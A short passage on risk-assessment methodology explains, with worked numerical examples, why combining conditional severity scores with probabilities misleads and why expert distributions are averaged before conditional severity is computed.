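Multiplying conditional severity by the probability of at least substantial harm avoids counting that probability twice, but the result is still misleading because the severity levels are so unequal. The scores are 3.5 × 0.50 = 1.75 for A and 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 for B, which makes A look larger. With the dollar amounts used earlier, the average loss given at least substantial harm is about $100 billion for A and $1 trillion for B. Multiplying these by 50% and 10% gives the correct expected losses, about $50 billion for A and $100 billion for B.

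The new axis would ignore minor harms, and it would be unstable when experts assign very little probability to the top three levels. For example, a risk with a 2% chance of substantial harm has a conditional severity of 3, but moving one of those two percentage points to "catastrophic" raises it to 4.

Analysts would also have to average the experts' distributions before calculating conditional severity. Suppose one expert sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and another sees a 90% chance of substantial harm, with no other harm in either case. Their conditional severities are 5 and 3, which average 4. But the average distribution has a 45% chance of substantial harm and a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the correct figure is (1.35 + 0.25) / 0.50 = 3.2. The average of 4 is too high because it gives the rare catastrophe as much weight as the much likelier substantial harm.
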